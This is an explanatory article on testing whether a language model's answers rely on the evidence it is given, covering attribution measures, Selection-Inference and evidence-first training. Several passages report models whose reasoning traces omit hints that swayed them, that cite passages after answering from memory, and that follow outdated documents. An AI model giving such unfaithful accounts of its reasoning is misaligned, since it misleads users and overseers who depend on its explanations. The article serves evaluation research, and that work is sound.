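# Testing whether a language model's answer rests on the evidence it was given

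## Correct, supported and relied on: three properties of an answer

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Training encodes many facts in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and researchers call this store parametric memory. Many systems also give the model documents along with the user's question. The documents may come from a search engine, a company's files or the user's own upload, and fetching them automatically is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Any text that accompanies the question is called the model's context, or supplied evidence.

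A model given a document can answer from the document or from what it learned in training, and the answer usually doesn't show which it used. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of standard evaluation: when the right passage is in the context and the model answers correctly, a right-or-wrong score can't show whether the model extracted the answer from the passage or recited it from memory. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish three properties: whether the answer is correct, whether the document supports it, and whether the model relied on the document to produce it.

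An answer is *correct* if it matches the truth (or, in a benchmark, the reference answer), however the model arrived at it. It is *supported* if it follows from the supplied evidence, even if that evidence is false or the model didn't use it. It *relies* on the evidence if the evidence caused it, so that changing the relevant part would change the answer.

### One bridge, several answers

Suppose a model is given a passage that says "Construction of the Golden Gate Bridge began in 1933, and the bridge opened in 1937", and is asked when the bridge opened. It may take 1937 from the passage. But the bridge is famous and its opening year must appear in many training documents, so the model may just as well produce 1937 from memory and then cite the passage because it agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.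 In their example, a model that has "Berlin" in its weights as the capital of Germany can cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, and its output will be identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document.

If the passage is edited to give 1957 as the opening year, a model that follows it answers 1957, which is supported but false. A model that answers from memory instead gives the true year, 1937, which the edited passage does not support. A model could also misread the original passage, pick up the wrong date and answer 1933. In that case the passage caused an answer that it does not support.

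| What the model does | Opening year in the passage | Answer | Correct | Supported | Relies on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the year from the passage | 1937 | 1937 | yes | yes | yes |
| Recalls the year and cites the passage | 1937 | 1937 | yes | yes | no |
| Follows the edited passage | 1957 | 1957 | no | yes | yes |
| Ignores the edited passage | 1957 | 1937 | yes | no | no |
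| Misreads the passage | 1937 | 1933 | no | no | yes |

A model gives the same answer whether it reads the year from the passage or recalls it from memory, so the output alone can't distinguish the two. Changing the year in the passage from 1937 to 1957 can distinguish them, because a model that was reading should now answer 1957, and one that was recalling should still answer 1937. The inference isn't certain, because a model might use the passage as long as it looks sensible and rely on memory only when the two conflict, and the edit creates that conflict. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the passage didn't determine the answer after the edit, but only suggests that it didn't determine the original answer.

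Real documents can support a false answer without anyone tampering with them, as in the supported-but-false row. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose accepted answer has changed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned a forty-year-old doctrine of deference to federal agencies, so any older text explaining that doctrine now supports an outdated answer. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided, added one genuine but outdated document, and counted how often the answer became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the correct answers from Meta's Llama and 37% of those from Alibaba's Qwen became wrong. With an instruction to follow it, the figures were 66% and 75%. In a smaller stress test, the outdated documents also led a stronger model,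 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to give wrong answers to 74 of 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly.

### What counts as support

The usual precise definition of "follows from the evidence" comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under its standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

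Most of the definition specifies what *s* is. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until we know who he was and when, so the test applies to a standalone paraphrase of the sentence in its context, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." The time of speaking also matters, because the truth of "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when someone says it. The source need not contain the statement word for word. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968 supports the claim about his age, even though the number 25 does not appear in it.

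Human raters apply the test in two stages. They first read the model's output without the source and decide whether they can understand it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports *all* of the information in the output. The output fails if any span is unsupported, or if the wording misleads or omits important context. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at the start was crucial for strict ratings. Raters who can see the source can overlook vagueness in the output by filling in the gaps themselves. Five people rated each example.

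Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the standard and treat the quality of the source as something to measure separately. The bridge answer of 1957 therefore passes, since "according to the passage, the bridge opened in 1957" is accurate. The standard also doesn't cover how the model produced the answer.

### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names the two meanings that "attribution" had acquired. A *corroborative* attribution points to a source that backs a statement, whether by containing the same words, by paraphrase or by entailment (the statement follows logically from the source). The same sources would back the statement if a different model had written it. A *contributive* attribution points to a source that helped bring the statement about. It is always specific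 to one model, because it rests on a counterfactual about that model.

Worledge and colleagues defined contribution for training data, where the counterfactual is a model trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, carried the distinction over to supplied context, where the counterfactual is far cheaper: delete a sentence from the context and see what happens to the response. One of their measures is the drop

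log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C₋ₖ, Q)

where R is the original response, Q the question, C the full context, and C₋ₖ the context without the *k* sentences that scored as most important. A large drop means that those sentences were holding the response up. To get the scores, ContextCite removes random subsets of sentences, records how the probability of the response changes, and fits a simple linear model in which each sentence has a weight. Few sentences usually matter, so few trials suffice; in one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough. For the misread bridge date the two kinds of attribution come apart neatly. A search for corroboration of "opened in 1933" finds nothing, while a contributive method should point to the very sentence that the model misread.

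Deletion is less informative, however, when the model already knows the answer. In the bridge example, if 1937 is in both the passage and the model's weights, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that such a score is ambiguous because the passage may be irrelevant, or relevant but redundant. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked pieces of context before and after extra training put some of the same knowledge into a model's weights. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical.

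Trinh and colleagues treat this as a fault in the methods, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its credit whatever the model has memorised. That seems half right. If the question is whether the text made a difference, a low score is accurate for a passage the model no longer needs. But the low score does not show that the passage fails to support the answer. Low reliance is to be expected for famous facts, and it does not mean that the model cannot read.

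### Who needs more than a correct answer

In a quiz about bridges, it doesn't matter whether the model took the year from the evidence or from memory, but the source does matter when the model's memory lacks the answer or contains an outdated one.

If a model got its benchmark score by reciting public facts, the score is weak evidence of how it will handle private documents, such as a firm's contracts, that are not in its training data. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* suggests that very large models may owe part of their apparent lead on RAG benchmarks to memorisation. If so, the lead would shrink on documents that no model has seen.

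Updated documents are harder, because the model remembers an answer that is now wrong. In the main medical test by Ahmed and colleagues, all twelve models got all or nearly all of the questions right on guidance that had changed long ago. Most did clearly worse on recent changes, where OpenAI's GPT-4o got 76% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. A model can also answer with the old fact by default even when it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases, and putting a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61–81% of them.

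A current document should fix this if the model relies on it, but the evidence on how often models do so is mixed. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews experiments from 2024 in which supplied text shifted models' answers less for facts that change often than for facts that never change, the reverse of what a user would want. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) also notes that a system sometimes answers from outdated memory instead of newer context. However, in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, and Augenstein reports that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject the supplied text. The problem seems real but far from universal, and its frequency seems to depend a good deal on the facts and the documents.

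In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust, even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A random citation will fail such a check, but a post-rationalised one can pass because the passage does support the statement, and the reader may then wrongly believe that the model worked from the source. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where complicated documents make support difficult to check and readers may rely on that belief instead.

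There is a good case for checking only whether the evidence supports an answer, and not whether the model relied on it. Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact-checking as uses of attribution that need only corroboration. If the available sources are trustworthy, current and consistent with each other, a claim that one of them supports can be taken as true, however the model arrived at it. Similarly, a historian checking a footnote wants to know whether the archive supports the sentence, not whether the author visited the archive before or after reaching a conclusion. Support is also much easier to establish, because it takes one output and one passage, while testing reliance takes repeated runs of the model under altered conditions.

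This argument seems right for a single claim that somebody checks. It fails when nobody checks, or when the person asking runs the system and has to predict what it will do with next month's documents. Reliance is also not good in itself. The outdated medical documents did damage because the models relied on them, and Ahmed and colleagues call for selective trust, meaning reliance on evidence that still applies. Large models can do this when the prompt explicitly states when the old guidance lapsed. With that statement, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, whereas dates alone had little effect.

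### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many current models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before their final answer. A reader can check whether the trace mentions the passage, but this may not show whether the answer relied on it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. It argues that people should not grade an explanation's faithfulness by judging its quality, because anyone who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human-written reference explanations don't help either, since they record what the model *should* have done.

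An explanation's usefulness to the reader does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what influenced the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure it by degree.

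A trace over supplied evidence also raises the question of whether its steps agree with that evidence. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call a step context-faithful if every claim in it is directly supported by the supplied text or validly deduced from it. They contrast this with process faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the passage gives 1937 and the trace reads "the passage gives 1937, so the answer is 1937", but the model actually took the year from memory. The step is context-faithful, but the trace is not process-faithful. If the passage instead has the edited year and the trace reads "1957 must be a misprint, the bridge opened in 1937", the step is not context-faithful because it contradicts the supplied evidence, though the trace may accurately record the model's reasoning.

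Reasoning traces do leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie gave six small open models questions in science, arithmetic and general knowledge, first on their own and then with the correct answer included in the prompt as the user's guess. For each model, they read the traces from 30 cases in which adding the guess changed a wrong answer to a right one, so the guess had clearly influenced the answer. Depending on the model, 90–100% of the traces never acknowledged the guess. Between 36% and 59% of those traces were nevertheless logically sound derivations of the answer, so a careful reader would find nothing wrong with them. One person annotated the traces, and Richards and colleagues claim only that the behaviour exists.

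Larger tests suggest that the rate varies widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions for twelve open reasoning models, and found that they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A hint also differs from a cited document, and a model that does not mention a user's guess might still mention a passage it was told to use. But a trace that does not mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

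### Ways of measuring, and an overworked word

Evaluators have three kinds of measurement to work with.

- They can compare texts, asking whether the answer follows from the passage, and leave the judgement to human raters, to an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, also called a natural language inference or NLI model) or to a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output).
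- They can compare the passages that the model selected or cited with gold evidence, meaning the passages that a benchmark's makers marked as needed for the answer.
- They can intervene, by editing, removing or replacing evidence and watching whether the answer changes with it.

Only intervention directly tests whether a model relied on the evidence, because a model can pick out every gold passage and still answer from memory. Text comparisons also make errors, and human labels are an imperfect standard for measuring them. Ahmed and colleagues' automatic judge matched the final human labels on 92.5% of responses, but the two annotators had agreed on only 76% before a third settled the disputes.

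Some studies test for reliance by choosing material on which memory and evidence should give different results. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gives models documentation for programming functions that have changed. A model judge first decides whether the generated code makes any attempt to adopt the change. A model working from memory would use the old function, so adopting the new one is decent evidence that the model relied on the documentation. The evaluators then run the code that passes, as a separate check on whether it is correct.

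Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and 300 evaluation metrics in this area and found inconsistent terminology throughout, with "cite", "attribute" and "quote" all used for similar work. The most confusing term is "faithfulness". Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work on cited answers often uses "answer faithfulness" to mean only that the cited document supports the statement. They reserve "citation faithfulness" for cases where the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Pham and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that a step agrees with the supplied text, while Young uses it to mean that a trace admits to the hint that swayed the answer. A model could score well on any one of these measures and badly on the others.

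Even researchers who agree on what faithfulness means can measure different rates of it. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

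## Selection-Inference: a system built so that reasoning can use only selected statements

One way to find out whether a model relies on the evidence it was given is to run the finished model repeatedly on altered evidence. Another is to build the system so that it can reach an answer only through the evidence. DeepMind built two such systems in 2022, and the idea that a language model should select its evidence before each step of reasoning came from them.

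*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) first tested language models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models were fairly good at drawing a single conclusion from one or two statements, but poor at chaining several conclusions together. Even a model with 280 billion parameters averaged only 13.6% above chance on the multiple-choice logic tasks. The paper therefore splits each step of reasoning in two. A selection step picks a few statements from the context, and an inference step draws one new conclusion from them. The conclusion then joins the context for the next round.

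On ten logic tasks, with five worked examples in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model working this way got 58.75% of the answers right. The same model got 41.32% when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model forty times larger got 44.03% when it wrote a chain of thought.

This first system ran for a fixed number of steps and took its last conclusion as the answer. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) added a way to decide when to stop, a way to search among alternative lines of reasoning, and tests of whether the answers depended on the context. It too used 7-billion-parameter models, which are very weak by 2026 standards, so the error rates below are a poor guide to current models, but the design doesn't depend on model size.

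### The parts of the system

The selection model receives the question and the context, in which every statement carries a label such as "sent 3". It outputs only labels, and ordinary code replaces each label with its statement, so the model can't add a statement of its own. When Creswell and colleagues let a model write out its selection freely, the output often included made-up facts. They first addressed this by having the model score each statement in the context and taking the highest-scoring one. They switched to labels when they trained a model specifically for selection.

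The inference model receives only the selected statements, not the question, the rest of the context or the earlier steps. If it also received the question, it could write a conclusion that answered the question but didn't follow from the statements.

After each inference, a third model, the halter, receives the question and the new inference and outputs whether the question can now be answered. If it can't, the system selects statements again and makes another inference. If it can, the halter receives a second prompt containing the inference and the answer choices, but not the question, and picks the choice that most closely matches the inference. If the system reaches its step limit first, it returns "Unknown".

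The selection model samples its output, so the same question can lead to many different reasoning traces. A fourth model, the value function, scores these traces as they grow. Its score is the log probability that the latest step is "correct", meaning both logically sound and on the shortest route to the answer. The system uses these scores for a beam search. It keeps the best *B* partial traces, generates *P* possible next steps for each, scores all *B* × *P* results, and keeps the best *B* again, repeating this until every remaining trace has halted. To make examples of bad steps for training the value function, Creswell and Shanahan took good steps, replaced one of the needed statements with a random one, and had the inference model draw a conclusion from the altered set.

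The system's parts were trained separately, on datasets with written proofs, and the whole system was never trained to get final answers right. This matters for one of the objections below.

### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan use terms from logic to define what the system should produce. Let *C* be the context. Each reasoning step *k* consists of a selection *sₖ* (a set of statements) and an inference *iₖ* (a single statement).

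- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection *sₖ* either belongs to *C* or is an earlier inference *iⱼ*, with *j* < *k*.
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every inference *iₖ* follows logically from its selection *sₖ*.

One example in the Selection-Inference paper is a question about which measure would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The choices are giving pilots feedback on their performance, giving passengers flight information, adding aircraft and adding runways. The context has three statements: (1) a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, (2) airports have runways, and (3) more pathways usually mean less traffic congestion in the area.

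| Step | Selection | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statements 1 and 2 | An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes |
| 2 | The inference from step 1, and statement 3 | More runways at an airport usually mean less congestion there |

After step 1, the halter has only a fact about what runways are, which doesn't answer the question, so the system continues. After step 2, it has a statement that closely matches the fourth choice, and it returns "increasing the number of runways at the airport". The trace is connected because step 2 uses one statement from the context and one earlier inference. It is also valid, at least by the relaxed standards of school science, because each inference follows from the statements selected for it.

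A valid trace ends in a statement that the context supports, whether or not the statement is true. But most adults could pick the fourth choice without the context, so an example like this can't show that a model relied on it.

### Taking the evidence away

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the system relied on its evidence by running it on contexts that could not support an answer. A system that relies on its evidence should do badly on these contexts.

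They used two datasets. EntailmentBankQA consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, together with the statements needed to answer them. They replaced each question's context with one from a different question. ProofWriter consists of artificial puzzles, with facts such as "Gary is kind", rules such as "If someone is red and kind then they are smart", and a statement to judge true or false. They removed the facts, which made a valid proof impossible.

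They compared the system, without its beam search, with two models of the same size. One wrote a whole proof and then the answer in a single pass. The other was EntailmentWriter, an earlier proof-writing model, which they extended to give an answer after its proof.

| System | Science questions, right context | Science questions, random context | Puzzles, full context | Puzzles, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
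| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

The Selection-Inference system lost far more accuracy than the others in both tests, as it should if its answers depended on the context. But the science questions shown in Creswell and Shanahan's paper have four choices each, so blind guessing would get about 25%. The proof-then-answer model's 30.0% is therefore weak evidence that it was recalling science from training, and it may mostly have been guessing.

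The Selection-Inference system scored below the guessing rate because it could return "Unknown", which is the right response to an irrelevant context. The gap between 9.4% and 30.0% therefore reflects both the restrictions on what each part receives and the option of not answering. Testing a model that writes its proof freely but has the same halter would separate these effects. Creswell and Shanahan built such a model, but they don't report how it did on a random context.

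On the puzzles, a guess is right half the time. EntailmentWriter scored barely above that even with the full context, so removing the facts could hardly lower its score. The proof-then-answer model scored about 15 points above chance with the facts and about 11 points above chance without them, so most of its apparent skill didn't come from combining facts with rules. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the model may look for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. For example, if the puzzle asks whether Gary is smart and one of the rules ends in "then they are smart", the answer is probably "true".

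Their own system may have used the same shortcut. They report that it correctly declined to answer in 69.7% of the rules-only cases. If that is a share of all the questions, as the 29.5% is, the system gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of them and was right nearly every time it did answer. Guessing can't achieve that accuracy on true-or-false questions. A plausible explanation is that the selection model, which receives the question, picked the rule with the matching conclusion, and the inference model then stated that conclusion although nothing had established the rule's conditions.

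Both tests also measure reliance only on average over a dataset, so they can't show which statement a particular answer depended on. Showing that requires editing a single fact.

### Invented facts and the cost in accuracy

The labels worked as intended. On EntailmentBankQA, the Selection-Inference system used made-up facts in at most 1% of problems, and Creswell and Shanahan attribute these cases to badly formatted output that a filter could catch. The proof-then-answer model made up facts in 10% of problems when the context held only the needed statements (Task 1) and in 60% when it also held distractors (Task 2). On ProofWriter, however, the models that could write freely also made up almost no facts, perhaps because the puzzles are so artificial that general knowledge is of little use.

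With beam search, the full system reached 88.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 65.4% for the proof-then-answer model. On EntailmentBankQA, it reached 83.2% on Task 1 and 72.9% on Task 2.

The best way to see how the restrictions affect accuracy is to compare the restricted system with a model that writes its proof freely but uses the same halter and search. The unrestricted model did slightly worse on ProofWriter (85.4%) and Task 1 (82.9%), but 3.3 points better on Task 2 (76.2%), where an evaluator who scored only answers would prefer it. However, it used made-up facts in 40% of the Task 2 problems, while the restricted system almost never used a premise from outside the context. That seems worth the lower accuracy on Task 2 wherever someone has to check the reasoning.

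The system's accuracy was also higher when questions on which it returned "Unknown" were excluded. It was then nearly perfect on ProofWriter and 83.7% on Task 2.

### Where the guarantee stops

Creswell and Shanahan say that their system is guaranteed to produce valid traces if the inference model draws correct conclusions. The design restricts that model to the selected statements but does not ensure that it reasons correctly from them. Examples in the paper show how its inferences can go wrong.

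In the puzzle about Gary, the system had to show that he was smart, using the rule that people who are red and kind are smart. The selection model chose the rule and then the statement "Gary is kind" twice, and the inference model concluded that Gary was smart. The answer was right and the trace was connected, but the last step was invalid because the system hadn't established that Gary was red, which would have taken several more steps.

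The value function gave that trace one of the lowest scores. But it gave one of its ten highest scores on ProofWriter to a trace with a similar error. A rule in that trace applies to anything that is green *and* needs the mouse. The system applied it because the dog was green and the bald eagle needed the mouse, and it again reached the right answer.

Tested on its own with valid selections, the inference model was at least 99.9% accurate on these puzzles. When the selection is incomplete, as in the two cases above, the model can still produce the conclusion that the rule would have supported. On the science questions, its accuracy was only 64% even with valid selections, according to an automatic measure that compares its wording with a reference.

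Invented details can also enter through the inference step. For a question about why fanning makes a wood fire burn hotter, the inference model received two statements about oxygen and fire and concluded that fanning increases the amount of burning woodchips, though no statement in the context mentions woodchips. This conclusion was added to the context, and the system selected it as a premise in the next step. The trace still counts as connected because the definition allows any earlier inference as a premise.

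The halter can also use outside knowledge. One question asks what kind of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, with "moist and warm" and "dry and warm" among the choices. The system's last inference was that an air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm. The halter correctly chose "moist and warm". The context supports "moist" with a statement that such air is humid, but the halter doesn't receive the context, and the last inference mentions only warmth. The halter therefore probably got "moist" from what it had learned in training about ocean air, or by luck. This trace scored highest among the three-step problems.

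Another objection is that the selection model still receives the question, even though the inference step does not. On the science questions, the selection model also receives the answer choices, so it might already be biased towards one of them and pick statements that lead to it.

Researchers had raised this problem about older systems in which one model selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector for film reviews that classifies the whole review itself, then passes on only the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. The second model can get the verdict by counting the words, so its answer depends on the selection, but the selected words don't explain why the review is positive or negative.

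Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether such a code was possible in real systems. They tried to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words, and usually did better than chance. On a news dataset with four classes, they predicted 35–42% of decisions correctly, depending on the system. They note that the systems could have used the positions, but that this result doesn't prove they did.

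A secret code of this kind seems unlikely in Selection-Inference. The two models were never trained together, so the inference model had no opportunity to learn a code, and it works from whole statements. But separate training doesn't rule out a subtler failure that needs no code, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the dominant selector. The selector makes its decision from one part of the text, then passes on a different part that will lead the second model to the same decision.

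In the first DeepMind paper, Creswell and colleagues had their system infer an animal's colour from other animals of the same kind. Given that Brian is a lion and Brian is white, it infers that lions are often white, and so that Greg the lion is white. They point out that if the context contained a white lion and a green one, the trace would show which of them the system had used. That is useful, but the trace would not show why the system used that lion. A selection model that has learned from training that lions are rarely green might pass over the green one every time, and each trace could still look reasonable.

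In such a case the answer relies on the selected statement, but the model's memory determines which statement it selects. The random-context and rules-only tests can't detect this, because they remove the evidence instead of offering evidence on both sides. Evaluators have since begun to study how models choose evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines confirmation bias in a language model's choice of evidence to test, and treats it as a separate problem from biased interpretation of evidence the model already has.

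Finally, the system needs a context sufficient to answer the question, which Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge is unlikely in most real settings. Even a sufficient context can be hard to use if it is long. For a Task 2 question about the main function of a tree's trunk, the context included the needed statement that the trunk supports the tree, along with a distractor about cell walls. The system began reasoning about cell walls instead, repeated the same inference four times and returned "Unknown".

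Later tests suggest that this problem is common. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Selection-Inference on Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, with examples in the prompt and no special training. The success rate fell with each further inference, as new conclusions made the context longer. When the system wrongly gave up on a puzzle, only 29% of its traces were free of repeated inferences. They propose reasoning backwards from the statement in question, looking for rules that would establish it, which avoids searching for a useful combination of statements.

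### Why a single pass lacks these barriers

When one model writes its evidence, reasoning and answer in a single pass, each new word can depend on everything before it, including the question and the whole context. The model writes its premises as free text, so it can invent them. Because it has the question throughout, it can also write conclusions to fit the question, or ignore its reasoning and answer from memory. Prompting the model to quote its evidence first changes the order of the text but removes nothing from the model's input.

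Kazemi and colleagues took 50 puzzles that PaLM had answered correctly in a single pass, using a chain of thought, and checked the proofs by hand. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. The most common fault, in 48% of the cases, was an invented fact or rule, which usually gave the model a shortcut to the right answer.

EntailmentWriter has only one of the barriers. Like Selection-Inference, it refers to statements by label, and it invented almost no facts. But it has the question available when it writes its inferences. In one proof that Creswell and Shanahan print, the question is whether the cat sees the cat. EntailmentWriter selects the rule that all nice things are young and the fact that the cow is nice, then wrongly infers that the cat is nice. After two more similarly flawed steps, it concludes that the cat sees the cat.

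*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of separation more directly, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude. The model broke a question into subquestions and answered them either all in one pass or each in a fresh context without the original question. The researchers supplied no documents, so the study tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether it depends on evidence.

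When the experimenters added misleading cues to the input, such as a user's suggested answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with an ordinary chain of thought, 16.0 points with subquestions answered in one pass, and 3.6 points with subquestions answered in separate contexts. So separating the contexts, rather than the question-and-answer format alone, reduced the effect of the cues. Separate contexts also made the final answer more sensitive to mistakes that the experimenters inserted into the reasoning. However, accuracy was lower with separate contexts, at 81.8% compared with 86.0% for the ordinary chain of thought.

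Current systems also limit what the model can see, but not always at the same step. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), a model reads paragraphs one at a time and keeps notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs, while code stores an exact copy of each paragraph. A final call then gives the same model the question and the stored text, but not the notes or the provisional answer. When the system had to search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, this final call raised the score for overlap with the correct answer by 21.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and by 6.9 points for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

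This barrier protects the answer from earlier mistakes in reasoning, but the model could still answer from memory without using the paragraphs, because the final call includes the question. In their main tests, on three datasets of questions that each require several facts, Diehl and Lim also found many failures that better evidence wouldn't have prevented. Depending on the model and dataset, 18–37% of all questions ended without an exactly matching answer even though the system had read every paragraph marked as necessary.

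One of their follow-up experiments does bear on reliance. They took the failures in which a needed paragraph was missing and repeated the final call. The new answers matched the reference exactly in 1.4% of cases with the original paragraphs and 26.8% with the missing paragraphs added. The added text therefore turned a wrong answer into a right one for roughly a quarter of those questions.

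## Quoting evidence before reasoning in general-purpose models

Selection-Inference restricts what each of its models receives. Most people use a single general-purpose model instead. The simplest way to get something similar from one is to use an evidence-first method, which asks the model to quote its evidence before it reasons.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, developed one of the most thorough versions. Their format, Evidence-Augmented Reasoning (EAR), has four labelled parts, which the model writes in a fixed order:

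- *Analysis*: what information the question requires and how to look for it, without answering yet.
- *Evidence*: word-for-word quotations from the documents.
- *Reasoning*: a step-by-step explanation of how the quotations lead to the answer.
- *Answer*: a short final answer, which the prompt says must come solely from the quotations.

The format puts a quotation before every answer, and a reader can check that quotation quickly. But the model writes all four parts in a single pass, so it can still answer from memory. The prompt also asks for quotations that "directly support the final answer", so the model needs at least a rough answer before it can choose them. It can recall an answer, quote a sentence that contains it, and then "derive" the answer from the quotation, which would still be post-rationalisation even though the citation comes first.

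### A reward for good evidence

Guan and colleagues also trained models to do this better, using reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Training on long documents usually rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as careful reading. Their method, Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization (EAPO), adds a reward for the quotations:

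R = 0.1 R_f + 0.3 R_e + 0.6 R_a

R_f is 1 if the response follows the format. Otherwise it is 0, and the response gets no other reward. R_a is 1 if a model judge finds that the answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. For R_e, another language model (the reward model) compares the evidence from all six responses to a question and scores each response's evidence from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The program then subtracts the average total for the six responses from each response's total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the six totals.

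Because of that last step, only differences within the group matter. If all six answers are right, or all six are wrong, an answer-only reward gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. With EAPO, the quality of the evidence still separates them.

Under these weights, a right answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one, since it can earn 0.7 even with the worst evidence, while a wrong answer with the best evidence can earn only 0.4. When Guan and colleagues raised the evidence weight to 0.5 and lowered the answer weight to 0.4, average accuracy fell from 63.1% to 59.2%, the same as with no evidence reward. They suggest that too much weight on the evidence distracts the model from the answer. The new rewards are consistent with this explanation, since a wrong answer with the best evidence can earn 0.6, more than the 0.5 a right answer can earn with the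 worst evidence.

The reward has two gaps that matter for reliance on evidence. The reward model's prompt contains the question and the competing quotations but not the documents, so it cannot distinguish an accurate quotation from a convincing invented one. Guan and colleagues also retrain the reward model every 20 steps, using only cases where it scored the evidence as good and the answer was right, or scored the evidence as poor and the answer was wrong. This discards right answers with poorly scored evidence, the cases that look most like answers from memory.

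### Is finding the evidence the hard part?

EAPO is based on an earlier experiment in which Guan and colleagues tested whether poor evidence or poor reasoning limited models' performance. They used MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions each require several facts from different passages. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got 45.0% of the questions right without further training. The model wrote alternative sets of evidence or lines of reasoning, and an evaluator picked the best.

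| What the evaluator judged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evidence, using a model that ranks texts by relevance | +5.5 points |
| Evidence, using a model judge | +9.0 points |
| Evidence, using a stronger model judge | +11.0 points |
| Reasoning only | none |
| Evidence and reasoning | slightly worse than evidence alone |

In a further test, the researchers gave the model high-quality evidence extracted by a stronger model, and accuracy reached 63.0%. They conclude that finding the evidence is the "true bottleneck" and that the model reasons well enough once it has the evidence.

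The gain from choosing better evidence looks solid, but the conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow. When the evidence stayed the same, the model's alternative lines of reasoning had the same core logic and conclusion 96.5% of the time. A judge can't improve on the model by choosing among near-copies, whether the model reasoned well each time or repeated the same mistake.

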